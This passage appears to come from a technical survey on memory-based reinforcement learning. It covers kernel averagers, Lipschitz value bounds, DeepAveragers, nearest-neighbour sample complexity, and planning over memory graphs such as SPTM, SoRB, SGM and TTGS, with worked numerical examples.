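Any starting weight other than 0 grows by 6.4% a round, and after 100 rounds it is almost 500 times as large. This happens because the fitted value for state 2 equals 0.4 times the target for state 1 plus 0.8 times the target for state 2. These coefficients sum to 1.2, which the definition of an averager rules out. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* draws the same contrast between linear models, which can amplify errors from one round to the next, and averagers, which limit how errors spread. A neural network can also amplify errors, because its outputs need not be averages of its targets.

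A function can be stable but useless for choosing actions, for example if it gives every state the mean of all stored values. Lizotte designed a constrained form of regression that always converges. On the three-state problem with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, it converged to values of 4.41, 8.82 and 0. The true values are 7.55, 6.90 and 0, so the method put the first two states in the wrong order.

Gordon also had the idea that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different one, which helps explain what averaging converges to. With nearest neighbours, the different environment is built from the recorded experiences. When the agent takes an action there, it draws one of the nearby recorded uses of that action at random, receives its reward and moves to the state that followed. The computed values are exactly right for this constructed environment, so they are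 right for the real one only as far as the two agree.

### Kernel-based reinforcement learning

Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a complete learning method on this principle. In the notation of Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2016), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it estimates

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i \kappa(s,s_i)\left[r_i + \gamma \hat{V}(\hat{s}_i)\right]$$

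The sum runs over every recorded use of action $a$. Each began in state $s_i$, produced reward $r_i$ and led to state $\hat{s}_i$. The weights $\kappa$ depend on distance and sum to 1, and $\hat{V}$ comes from value iteration on the patchwork. Because the method stores single steps rather than whole returns, it can join the start of one episode to the end of another, which MFEC can't do.

Ormoneit and Sen proved that the method reaches the same solution whatever values it starts from. They also proved that it is *consistent*, meaning that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero as the data for every action grow and the kernel narrows at a suitable rate. They point out that parametric estimates such as neural networks lack this property. NEC's kernel also produces weighted averages, but NEC keeps changing its keys during training, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

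The same analysis found that every method of estimating values is biased, typically more than in a comparable regression problem. One source of bias is taking the maximum over actions. If two actions are both worth 5 and noise puts their estimates at 4 and 6, the maximum is 6, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. Averaging over more cases reduces the noise but includes more distant cases.

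The method is not widely used because it requires too much computation. Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of transitions, so 100,000 transitions mean about ten billion operations per action. Barreto and colleagues replaced the full model with a fixed-size model built on a smaller set of artificial states, so computing time grows only linearly with the number of transitions. They used it to balance poles, schedule HIV drugs and suppress simulated epileptic seizures.

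### From distance to a bound

Consistency is a promise about unlimited data. To say anything about a finite record, one has to assume that values don't jump between the stored cases. The usual assumption is *Lipschitz continuity*. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L \cdot d(x,y)$$

for every pair of points, where $d$ is the distance between them. No slope is steeper than $L$.

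Suppose $L$ is 5, and the record holds noise-free values for one action under a fixed policy. A case at distance 0.2 from the current state has the value 8. The current value can differ from it by at most $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, so it lies between 7 and 9. Another case, at distance 1.0, has the value 3, so the current value must also lie between −2 and 8. Together, these limits place the true value between 7 and 8. An agent can therefore reject a neural estimate of 12 without knowing anything about the network. It should also reject the plain average of the two cases, 5.5.

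In general, with stored values $v_i$ at distances $d_i$,

$$\max_i\,(v_i - L d_i) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,(v_i + L d_i)$$

The guarantee depends on $L$. If the constant were 20, the same two cases would allow any value from 4 to 12, and the suspect estimate would just pass. Stored cases can prove that a proposed constant is too small. For example, the values of the two cases above differ by 5, so if the cases were only 0.9 apart, no function with constant 5 could fit them both. But no finite set of cases can prove that a constant is large enough, because the function may change sharply between any two of them.

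As in the corridor, a recorded return is only a lower bound on the best achievable value, so the upper limit does not hold for estimates of that value. To reject an estimate as too high, the agent needs stored values for the same policy that the network is evaluating.

Whether value functions are smooth at all depends on the environment. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a condition that Rachelson and Lagoudakis proved in 2010. Let $L_p$ measure how fast nearby states can move apart in one step, and $L_\pi$ how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. If the reward is also smooth and

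$$\gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi) < 1$$

then the action values have a finite Lipschitz constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a policy that takes the same action everywhere meets the condition only if nearby states separate by no more than about 1% per step. Systems in which small differences grow, such as a pole balanced upright, can easily break it. Values may still be smooth there, but this result no longer guarantees it.

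Randomness in the environment can smooth out jumps in action values, because each value averages over many possible next states. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Shah and Xie, 2018) shows that the optimal action values are Lipschitz continuous if the expected reward and the probability density of the next state both change smoothly with the current state. The result doesn't cover deterministic environments, which have no such density.

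### Bounds for whole plans

The bound above needs stored values, but recorded transitions are enough if the environment is deterministic and its dynamics and rewards are Lipschitz continuous. In *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues consider every possible environment that matches the recorded transitions and obeys the Lipschitz limits. The lowest return a sequence of actions would earn in any of these environments is a guaranteed minimum for its return in the real one. The agent picks the sequence with the highest guaranteed minimum.

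A simpler bound comes from piecing recorded transitions together. For a plan of $T$ steps, choose a recorded use of each planned action in turn. Step $t$ of this chain starts at $x_t$, earns $r_t$ and ends at $y_t$. The pieces don't quite join, because $x_t$ usually differs from the place where the previous piece ended, so the bound subtracts a charge for each gap:

$$J \ge \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{T-t}\, \lVert y_{t-1} - x_t \rVert, \qquad L_{T-t} = L_\rho \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} L_f^{\,i}$$

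Here $J$ is the plan's undiscounted return, $y_{-1}$ is the real starting state, and $L_\rho$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the dynamics. Suppose both constants are 1, and a three-step chain has rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The bound multiplies the gaps by 3, 2 and 1 and subtracts the results from the total reward, so the plan's return is guaranteed to be at least $10 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 9.6$.

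Early gaps lower the guarantee more because the error has longer to grow. If the distance between nearby states can grow by 10% per step ($L_f = 1.1$), a gap at the start of a 50-step plan lowers the guarantee by 1,164 times the gap's size. A gap of 0.01 therefore lowers it by 11.6. Such bounds are most useful for short plans, dense records or systems that pull nearby states together. Searching every sequence also takes a lot of computation, since two actions and 20 steps already give over a million plans.

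### DeepAveragers: charging for distance

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, gave up certainty about each plan to get a method that works on Atari games. They designed it for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent can't test an inflated estimate by acting on it. The method

1. turns each recorded state into a key with an embedding;
2. finds, for each recorded state and each action, the $k$ nearest recorded uses of that action;
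3. builds a finite decision problem in which the action leads to one of those neighbours' outcomes, less a cost for distance;
4. solves this problem by value iteration;
5. gives an unseen state a value by looking up its own neighbours and their solved values.

The resulting estimate is

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s'_i,a') - C\, d_i\right]$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$ and $C$ sets the cost. Although the embedding space is continuous, the problem stays finite because every action leads to a state in the record. Their implementation solved problems with a million states in under 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

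Suppose $k$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the immediate rewards are 0. One action has neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3 that led to states with values 8 and 6. Another has two neighbours at distance 3 that both led to states with value 10. Without a distance penalty, the actions score 6.3 and 9, so the planner chooses the second, even though its neighbours are far away. With a penalty of $C = 1$ per unit of distance, they score 6.1 and 6.0, so the planner chooses the first, whose neighbours are close.

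Shrestha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy's value satisfies

$$V^{\tilde{\pi}} \ge V^* - \frac{2\left(L\,\bar{d}_{max} + Q_{max}\,\epsilon\right)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}\ln\frac{2M_{N,k}}{\delta}}$$

$V^*$ is the best achievable value. The product $L\,\bar{d}_{max}$ is the error from using neighbours that aren't exact matches. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the values computed by looking one step ahead with the true dynamics, and $\bar{d}_{max}$ is the average distance from the worst-covered state-action pair to its $k$ neighbours. The product $Q_{max}\,\epsilon$ is the error from chance. $Q_{max}$ is the highest estimated value, and $M_{N,k}$ is the number of different neighbour sets that a record of $N$ transitions can produce. More neighbours reduce the chance error but usually increase the distance. Dividing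 by $1-\gamma$ accounts for errors that accumulate over a long future.

The bound gives only a weak guarantee. With $L = 5$, $\bar{d}_{max} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring chance, it allows the policy to fall short of the best one by 100, which is the entire return available if no reward exceeds 1 per step. The chance term is also large. For 100,000 transitions in four dimensions, with $k = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 2 if the paper's estimate of $M_{N,k}$ is correct, so the possible error is about twice the highest value. The theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on, above all the worst-covered state.

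The theorem also doesn't show why the cost $C$ helps. In the proof, raising $C$ increases the largest possible underestimate and reduces the largest possible overestimate by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. This holds only while $C$ is no larger than $L$, a condition missing from the theorem. Once $C$ exceeds $L$, distance can no longer cause overestimates, and raising $C$ further only adds pessimism.

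### What the cost did in practice

Experiments by Shrestha and colleagues provide evidence that the distance penalty $C$ matters. They first used CartPole, with the pole's true four-number state as the key so that no embedding could interfere. They collected 100,000 transitions from each of three sources: a random policy, a well-trained DQN, and a mixture of DQN policies with varying amounts of random action. With $C = 0$, the resulting policies were extremely poor on all three datasets. The averaging used in the 1990s is stable and convergent, but it failed here on a simple task with plenty of data because a planner that searches for high values will find actions that distant neighbours make look better than they are.

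A very large $C$ made the agent stay as close as possible to the recorded transitions. The agent did well with data from the trained policy, where nearly every recorded action was good, but failed on the other two datasets. At intermediate values, the exact choice of $C$ made little difference. The failure at high $C$ is the more instructive one for a safety check, because distance measures how unfamiliar an action is, not how bad it is. If the record contains many mistakes, similar mistakes will be at a small distance from it.

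Shrestha and colleagues compared three embeddings on eight Atari games: a convolutional network with random weights, the last hidden layer of a DQN trained on the recorded data, and the last hidden layer of a network trained to imitate the recorded actions. The imitation network was part of BCQ, an offline method that avoids actions rare in the data. With 2.5 million transitions, planning over the stored cases matched or beat the DQN or BCQ policy that supplied the embedding in every comparison except Breakout with the DQN embedding. It also usually beat the agent that had generated the data, which had trained on 10 million transitions. Random embeddings worked reasonably in some games, but the learned ones were far better overall.

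Since each comparison used the network's own features, the gains came from the record and the planner, not from better perception. Tuning also helped, because for each result the researchers tried six combinations of settings in the game itself and kept the best. An agent that can't safely try six policies would have to guess the cost setting. On the smaller datasets of 100,000 transitions, one combination fixed in advance still matched or beat the network in most cases, but with the imitation embedding it was significantly worse than BCQ in Space Invaders, Q*bert and Atlantis.

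Another advantage of keeping the record as a decision problem is that one can change the problem and solve it again. In a simulated room, an agent that had to reach a box scored 0.98. To simulate an agent that could no longer turn left, the researchers put a huge penalty on every left turn and solved the problem again. The agent then circled to the right and scored 0.96, with no new data. In another room, a short route to the box ran between cones, and touching a cone carried a 10-point penalty. With the ordinary solution, the agent usually took this route and scored 0.42. When the researchers solved the problem again with a 10% chance of a random action at every step, the agent took the long way round and scored 0.72. All of this used 25,000 steps of random movement and a random embedding.

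### The price in data

The distance to the nearest case shrinks as the record grows, but the rate depends on the number of dimensions $d$. To learn every value to within $\varepsilon$, an agent needs cases within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of every state. That takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ small regions, and in each region the agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to average out the noise. Shah and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of samples $T$ must grow as

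$$T \propto \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d+2}$$

Halving the error therefore requires $2^{d+2}$ times as much data, which is 64 times as much in four dimensions and about 4 million times as much in 20. The networks that produced DeepAveragers' Atari keys had 16 units in their last hidden layer, and the factor for 16 dimensions is about 262,000.

This lower bound applies to neural networks as well as nearest neighbours when smoothness is the only assumption about the task. If a network learns accurate values from far fewer samples, it must be exploiting another regularity, such as a rule that holds on every level of a game. A distance check that assumes only smoothness can't confirm that the rule applies in a new situation.

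Shah and Xie's own algorithm needs slightly more data than the minimum, with an exponent of $d+3$ instead of $d+2$. It divides the space into small balls, waits until the agent has tried every action in every ball, updates all the values together, and then waits again. Each wait can be very long. In one of their examples, every step has an even chance of sending the agent back to the start, whatever action it takes, so reaching the 20th state takes about a million steps on average.

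Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, closed the gap by wasting fewer samples. Their offline method never discards any, and their online method drops only the oldest, whose value estimates are the least reliable. Both achieve the best possible rate in $\varepsilon$, with exponent $d+2$. The number of neighbours has to grow with the length of the record, $T$, as $T^{2/(d+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a million samples call for about 100 neighbours in four dimensions and only three or four in 20. Looking further ahead also raises the offline bound on the number of samples needed, which grows as $(1/(1-\gamma))^{d+2}$. Moving from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $0.99$ in four dimensions multiplies that bound by a million.

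The assumptions behind these guarantees are hard to meet where safety matters. The policy that collects the data must try every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, and nobody would collect driving data that way. When the state space is unbounded, the guarantees cover only average accuracy, weighted by how often each state occurs, rather than accuracy in every state. That average can be high even when the estimates for rare emergencies are badly wrong.

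### When the network defines the distance

All the results so far take the distance as given. For images, agents usually measure distance between keys produced by a trained network, often the same network whose estimates need checking.

With its DQN embedding, DeepAveragers uses the DQN's last hidden layer as the key for looking up past cases. The DQN computes its action values as a weighted sum of the units in that layer, so it must give similar values to states with nearby keys. Shrestha and colleagues chose the layer for this reason, since their bound improves when values vary smoothly with the key. But the guarantee needs the *true* values to vary smoothly. If the DQN wrongly gives two situations similar keys, it also gives them similar values, and the lookup repeats the mistake.

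The extreme case is *feature collapse*, in which a network maps inputs that differ in important ways to almost the same key. Training encourages a network to ignore whatever doesn't help with the training data. Suppose a warehouse robot has never seen a spill on the floor. Detecting the shine of a wet surface never helped in training, so the network may place an aisle with a spill at a distance of 0.01 from an ordinary aisle with a value of 8. With $L = 5$, the bound puts the spill aisle's value between 7.95 and 8.05. If the robot slips and the true value is −100, the correct $L$ is at least $108/0.01 = 10{,}800$. This error can't be detected from the record, which contains no spills. DeepAveragers' distance penalty would also be negligible.

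This weakens distance as a novelty alarm, perhaps its most natural use. The alarm measures how far the current key is from its $k$-th nearest stored key and warns when that distance exceeds a threshold. (The Accountable Offline Controller, covered in a later section, uses a related signal that measures how badly a mixture of stored cases reproduces the current one.) To set the threshold, a developer can measure the distances for familiar situations and choose a value that, say, 99% of them fall below. These situations should come from whole episodes left out of the memory. Otherwise the nearest neighbour of each frame is the frame before it, and the threshold is far too low. Even a well-set alarm would go off by mistake about ten times in an episode of 1,000 familiar steps.

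False alarms and missed alarms have different causes. If the lights dim, an embedding that is sensitive to brightness can move every key a long way and set off the alarm when nothing important has changed. Collapse causes missed alarms because the embedding places unfamiliar inputs close to the stored ones. No choice of threshold fixes this, since the alarm measures distance only in the embedding space. A large distance is therefore a reason to look again, but a small one is weak evidence that the situation is familiar.

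The CartPole experiment indirectly tests whether distance can serve as a warning. When the key was the true state, policies were good with a penalty for distance and very poor without it. The Atari results suggest that learned keys keep enough information about distance to improve scores, but the agents played the same games that had supplied the data, and neither experiment introduced anything like the spill.

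One could measure distance in an embedding that doesn't depend on the network being checked. A random projection like MFEC's can't learn to ignore a spill, but a small patch of wet floor may change the embedding less than a change in lighting does. Another option is to constrain training so that inputs a certain distance apart must keep a minimum distance between their keys. This prevents the network from mapping those inputs to the same key, but someone still has to choose how to measure distance between inputs. For images, the obvious choice is to compare pixels, which can again give more weight to lighting than to a spill, the kind of problem learned embeddings were meant to solve.

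## Graphs built from visited states

A table of returns stores each experience with what followed it. A *memory graph* also stores how experiences connect. Its nodes are states the agent has visited, and an edge joins two nodes if the agent has moved from one to the other, or if a network predicts that it could. By following edges from different episodes, the agent can find a route or compute a value that it could not have gotten from any single episode.

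### How two recorded paths yield a third

In the junction example, the agent arrives from the north in one episode and from the west in another. Suppose the first episode starts at a north gate, one step from the junction, and leaves by an exit worth 2, while the second leaves by an exit worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, MFEC stores a value of 1.8 for walking from the north gate to the junction. If the north gate also has a side door worth 5 that the agent has used once, MFEC will take the side door, even though the two episodes contain every step of a better route.

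A graph has a single node for the junction, with both exits leading out of it. The agent can update each stored value by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where the maximum covers only the actions it has recorded in $s'$. The best recorded action at the junction is worth 10, so walking there from the north gate is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the agent ignores the side door. The rule has the same form as Q-learning's target, but an action that the agent never tried has no entry, so the arbitrary 50 from the corridor example can't get in.

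*Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Associative Memory* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that links stored states into a graph using observed transitions. The agent updates values backwards along each trajectory, so a reward at the end changes the value of the first state in one sweep. The graph then guides a network early in its training. In navigation tasks and Atari games, the agent needed significantly less experience to learn than earlier episodic agents.

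A value graph treats every recorded transition as repeatable, so a lucky outcome inflates the value of every state with a recorded path to it. This makes luck more dangerous than in a table like MFEC's, where a lucky outcome inflates only the values stored along its own episode.

A graph also passes values between episodes only where they share a node. In the Labyrinth mazes, MFEC almost never encountered the same view twice, so a graph that required exact matches would consist mostly of unconnected trajectories. It needs edges between states that are similar but not identical, and a way to determine which states are similar enough.

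(Some graphs of experience play no part in decisions. Topological Experience Replay, according to *StructRL* (2026), uses its graph mainly to choose the order in which a network trains on past transitions.)

### Routes through remembered images

A graph can also leave out rewards and store only which places connect. The agent then receives a goal, often as an image of the place to reach, and searches the graph for the shortest path. It can reuse the same graph for goals that nobody had in mind when the agent collected the data.

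Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, built an agent of this kind, SPTM, for three-dimensional mazes based on the video game Doom. Before each test, the agent gets about five minutes of footage of a person wandering through a maze new to the agent, with only images and no record of the person's actions or position. The agent keeps every fourth frame as a node. An edge connects two nodes if their frames are consecutive, or if a *retrieval network* identifies them as showing nearly the same place. The network learned to do this by classifying pairs of frames from a random walker's recordings in a training maze as close in time (at most 20 steps apart) or distant (at least 100).

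To reach a goal, the agent

1. finds the stored frames that best match its current view and the goal image;
2. computes the shortest path between them;
3. picks as its waypoint the farthest frame on that path that the retrieval network still rates as reachable;
4. lets a second network, also trained on random walks, choose actions that lead towards the waypoint.

The agent updates its position and waypoint as it moves. In seven test mazes, it reached 100% of its goals within the time limit, compared with 33.9% for the best of four agents that relied on networks alone. That best agent had a recurrent memory but no information about the goal, so it found goals only by chance. It still outperformed the two agents that were given the goal, which suggests that the baselines were weak.

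When Savinov and colleagues removed the predicted edges from their agent's graph, success in three validation mazes fell from 100%, 98% and 100% to 85%, 55% and 50%. The footage alone gives a graph that is one long line, so the agent has to retrace every detour the person made. In the third maze, predicted edges cut the average shortest path to a goal from 990 steps to 155.

Savinov and colleagues set a strict threshold for these edges and compared runs of frames rather than single ones. Perceptual aliasing still made it hard for the agent to work out where it was. An agent that located itself afresh from each frame reached only 52% of goals in the third maze. The full agent first searches the nodes near its last known position, and searches the whole graph only if none of them matches well enough.

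### Search on the Replay Buffer

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, replaced the judgement of similarity with a learned distance. Their method, SoRB, trains a network by reinforcement learning to reach goals, with a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Without discounting, the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ is then minus the number of steps between them:

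$$V(s,g) = -d(s,g)$$

An ordinary network can't output an infinite distance for a goal the agent can't reach. SoRB therefore predicts a probability for each number of steps, with one last category for everything beyond a limit. A version that didn't predict these probabilities did worse than choosing actions at random.

The nodes of the graph are observations from the replay buffer, which the agent uses as a memory when it acts. An edge joins two observations if the predicted distance between them is below a cutoff, and that distance is the length of the edge. The agent adds its current state and the goal to the graph, finds the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, and uses the trained policy to move to the first waypoint. If the goal is nearer than the waypoint and within the cutoff, the agent heads straight for the goal. If the graph contains no path to the goal, the agent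 relies on the policy alone, without support from the stored observations.

The method depends on a policy that works well over short distances but poorly over long ones, and the cutoff marks where its distance estimates become unreliable. In simulated houses the best setting was only 3 steps. A lower cutoff split the graph into disconnected pieces, so search found no path, while a higher one left more edges that the agent couldn't follow.

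In a house where the agent had trained, SoRB reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time. SPTM was a distant second, although its local policy did better than SoRB's when neither used search. SoRB's advantage came from the edges of its graph. SPTM's network learned how close two frames are for a random walker, whereas SoRB estimates distances for the policy the agent will follow, and its estimates predicted that policy's successes and failures more accurately.

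Eysenbach and colleagues then trained on 100 houses and tested on 22 others. SoRB reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away, while the same kind of policy without search reached under 20%. At 20 steps, the figures were 40% and close to zero. But SoRB had first collected 1,000 random observations in each new house, whereas the policy alone had only its current view and the goal image. The result shows that surveying an unfamiliar house and then searching works better than using the policy alone, but not how the agent would perform in a house it hasn't surveyed. A shorter survey might be enough, since 100 observations worked as well as 1,000 in a training house.

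In the new houses, the record supplied real places, while every distance between them came from a network trained elsewhere. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried using the lengths of paths found by search to correct the network's targets during training, but this slowed learning and sometimes prevented it. They suspect that Q-learning depends less on the absolute size of its errors than on how the errors differ between actions, and the correction may have increased those differences.

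### Why search finds the false short cuts

A single bad entry can do more damage in a shortest-path search than in a nearest-neighbour average. The average dilutes the error, but the search picks the route that looks shortest, which is usually one with a false short cut. Suppose the true route from a bedroom to a kitchen takes 30 steps, but the network has placed an edge of length 2 between two points on either side of a wall. If one point is 3 steps from the start and the other is 3 steps from the goal, the false route has length 8, and the planner will choose it every time. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an edge a *wormhole*.

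The number of possible wormholes, or false edges, grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of 1,000 observations has about a million ordered pairs. If the network wrongly rates one pair in 10,000 as close, the graph contains about 100 false edges. At the same error rate, a graph of 10,000 observations contains about 10,000 false edges. Each new observation therefore adds opportunities for error, whereas more data normally makes a nonparametric estimate more accurate. Even one false edge in a central place can spoil a large share of plans.

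SoRB counters this by training three networks separately and using either the average or the largest of their predicted distances. This raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away. Agreement between networks is weak evidence if they all process images in the same way. When the three networks shared their image-processing layers to save time, their errors became highly correlated and the wormholes came back.

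### Merging nodes and deleting edges

Emmons, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning*, reduce the number of false edges by keeping fewer nodes. Their method, SGM, merges two states only if they are interchangeable both as places to leave from and as places to reach. This condition is *two-way consistency*:

$$\max_{w}\,|d(s_1,w) - d(s_2,w)| \le \tau, \qquad \max_{u}\,|d(u,s_1) - d(u,s_2)| \le \tau$$

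Here $w$ and $u$ range over other states, and $\tau$ is a chosen tolerance. Comparing images alone would not be enough. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two similar pictures, one of a bottle standing near the edge of a table and one of the bottle about to fall. The agent can still move the bottle to safety only from the first state, so the outgoing distances differ and SGM keeps both states.

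If a path in the full graph has $k$ edges, the corresponding path in the merged graph is longer by at most $2k\tau$, because replacing either endpoint of an edge with its stand-in changes the edge's length by at most $\tau$. This bound is loose in practice. In their simplest maze, Emmons and colleagues used a tolerance of 5 and allowed edges of up to 10 steps, so a ten-edge route of 100 steps could grow to 200 within the bound. The bound also holds only if the merged graph still contains the edges of the corresponding path, but the method drops any edge above a cutoff and keeps only the nearest few neighbours of each node.

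More importantly, the bound applies to the network's estimated distances. If each estimate can be off by $\epsilon$, the bound grows by another $k\epsilon$. For an edge through a wall, $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole detour. Two-way consistency can't detect aliasing either. If two distant walls produce identical images, the network assigns them identical distances to everything else, so they pass the test.

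The remaining defence uses no prediction at all. In a *cleanup* phase, the agent picks random goals, plans routes and tries to follow them. Whenever it fails to get from one waypoint to the next, it deletes that edge and plans again. Merging makes this practical, because a small graph has few enough edges for the agent to test. Emmons and colleagues added SGM to three existing methods:

| Environment | Method | Success without SGM | Success with SGM |
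|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze with thin walls | SoRB | 28.0% | 100.0% |
| ViZDoom maze, from images | SPTM | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| SafetyGym maze, from images | A variant of SPTM | 68.2% | 92.9% |

In the point maze, the agent observes its coordinates. Emmons and colleagues thinned the walls so that two points could be close together but connected only by a long route. SoRB scored 28% there even after 400,000 steps of cleanup, because its dense graph had too many false edges to remove one at a time.

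The ViZDoom comparison needs some care because the researchers randomly cut SPTM's memory from 20,100 observations to 2,087, the size of SGM's graph, to make it manageable. A controller with no graph reached 42.7% of goals, slightly more than SPTM did with the reduced memory. With all 20,100 observations and 1.7 million edges, SPTM reached 55.0%. SGM beat that by less than 6 points, which is no larger than the uncertainty in the figures, though its graph is a tenth of the size.

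Most of the improvement in SafetyGym came from cleanup. SGM reached 38.2% of goals before cleanup and 92.9% after a million steps of it, while a graph thinned at random went from 31.2% to 64.6%. The agent therefore got its reliable map by testing predictions against the world, and it had to fail to follow an edge before deleting it. In a simulated maze, failing means bumping into a wall, but on a real robot the false edge might lead across a stairwell. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation ignores any damage done on the way to a goal. Cleanup also deletes the edge for a real passage if the controller fails to get through it once.

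Perceptual aliasing caused most of the remaining errors in ViZDoom. When Emmons and colleagues plotted the learned distances from one image to all others, most images with small distances were from around the agent, but several clusters were from distant parts of the maze. One planned route jumped between two far-apart walls that looked the same. SGM reduces such false matches by comparing up to 25 pairs of neighbouring frames and keeping the largest distance, but some remained. They had more effect on longer journeys, and SGM reached 92% of the nearest goals and 26% of the farthest.

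SPTM had reached every goal in mazes built from the same game, but it used better footage, recorded by a person. A person mostly walks down the middle of a hallway, where the view is distinctive, while a random walker spends much of its time facing blank walls, so many of its observations are nearly identical.

Choosing an action is also faster with a smaller graph, taking 0.077 seconds with SGM and 0.55 with SoRB in the point maze. Graph size matters more when an agent never stops exploring. *ATLAS* (2026) argues that graphs like SoRB's and SPTM's require too many resources for continual exploration of large environments, and it proposes a compressed graph with a memory limit. With any of these graphs, a person can audit a planned route before the agent sets off.

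### Recent graphs for simulated robots

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied graph search to policies that had already finished training. Their method, TTGS, samples states at random from an offline dataset, computes distances from the policy's own value function and leaves the policy unchanged. A strict cutoff like SoRB's can split the graph into disconnected pieces, so TTGS makes long edges very expensive instead. An edge of predicted length $D$ costs

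$$\tilde{w} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D < \tau \\ D \cdot 1000^{D/\tau} & \text{if } D \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 20 steps, an edge of length 10 has a weight of 10, and an edge of length 30 has a weight of about 950,000. The planner takes the long edge only when no chain of short ones exists.

The network's distances were also tested for consistency: a direct trip should never be longer than the same trip by way of a third state. Violations averaged at most 3.1 steps in groups of three states whose predicted distances all fell below the threshold, but more than 570 steps across all groups of three. The value function was therefore decent at estimating distances between nearby states but very bad at estimating them across the whole environment.

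In a giant maze, a simulated four-legged robot learned from short recorded trips that it had to join together. Search raised the HIQL policy's success rate from 1.4% to 78.6%, and from 4.4% to 78.1% for a simulated humanoid in the same kind of task. When the four-legged robot's dataset contained complete long journeys, search made almost no difference (65.8% against 65.0%). Replacing the network's distances with straight-line distances between body positions still gave 60.2% and 72.6% on the two joining tasks. Much of the gain therefore came from having recorded states to aim for, not from what the network had learned about the maze.

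TTGS helps only if the policy is reliable over short distances and the dataset covers the region between start and goal. It did not help in object-manipulation tasks, where the goals lay outside the recorded data. Opryshko and colleagues found that the length of the longest hop on a planned path, relative to the others, predicts whether search will help, so an operator can spot a gap in the data before the agent moves. But the penalty has no effect on a wormhole that the network predicts to be short. The mazes above give the robot its position directly, so aliasing produces few such wormholes there.

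Even an edge that the agent has travelled can mislead a planner. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots in a maze with two black holes, each of which sends the robot at random to one of three places, some of them dead ends. The dataset contains trips in which the jump landed near the goal, so an ordinary planner treats the black hole as a short cut and succeeds about a third of the time. Bae and colleagues call this a *path mirage*. MFEC makes a similar error when it treats a lucky draw as a reliable result.

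Their method, BGP, gives each edge a cost that depends on everything that followed in the record:

$$e_g(v_i,v_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; d(s_k,g) - d(s_i,g)\}\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is a state near node $v_i$, and $s_k$ ranges over the states that recorded paths from node $v_j$ reached. Suppose the robot is 20 steps from the goal, and the recorded jumps from a black hole ended 5, 35 and 50 steps from it. The increases are 0, 15 and 30, so the edge to the black hole has a cost of 15. An edge to a corridor whose continuations all end 18 steps from the goal has a cost of 0. If any continuation leads to a dead end, the cost is infinite and the edge is removed.

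For the four-legged robot in this maze, BGP reached 91.2% of its goals. Replacing only the new edge cost with the ordinary one lowered this to 44.3%. Choosing nodes at random did less harm, lowering it to 69.4%. BGP still planned routes through the black holes when a goal required them. But it can avoid a risky branch only if the dataset contains the bad outcomes, because a black hole would look safe if every recorded jump into it had ended well.

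So it matters which experiences go into the graph. In *HG2P*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw nodes preferentially from high-return experience, inspired by evidence that the hippocampus replays rewarded places more often. They report better results than earlier methods in simulated navigation and robot manipulation. High-return experience provides routes worth repeating, but in a maze like Bae and colleagues', preferring it would tend to leave out the failed jumps, without which a planner can't tell that a jump is risky.

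Nodes can also stand for steps in a household task. *What to Do Next?* (Bi and Xu, 2025) builds a graph from first-person demonstration videos in a simulated home, where the actions are instructions such as going to the kitchen or picking up a plate. The graph links scenes from different videos that allow the same action, and a transformer network uses the retrieved scenes to choose the next step. After each action, another network checks whether the matching scene still fits the goal. If it doesn't, the system gradually alters that scene's stored features until they pass the check. Bi and Xu report that this makes the plans more robust when an action goes wrong. The alteration also means that, after a mistake, the agent may plan from a scene that appears in none of the videos.

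## Using memory to correct or restrict a neural value estimate

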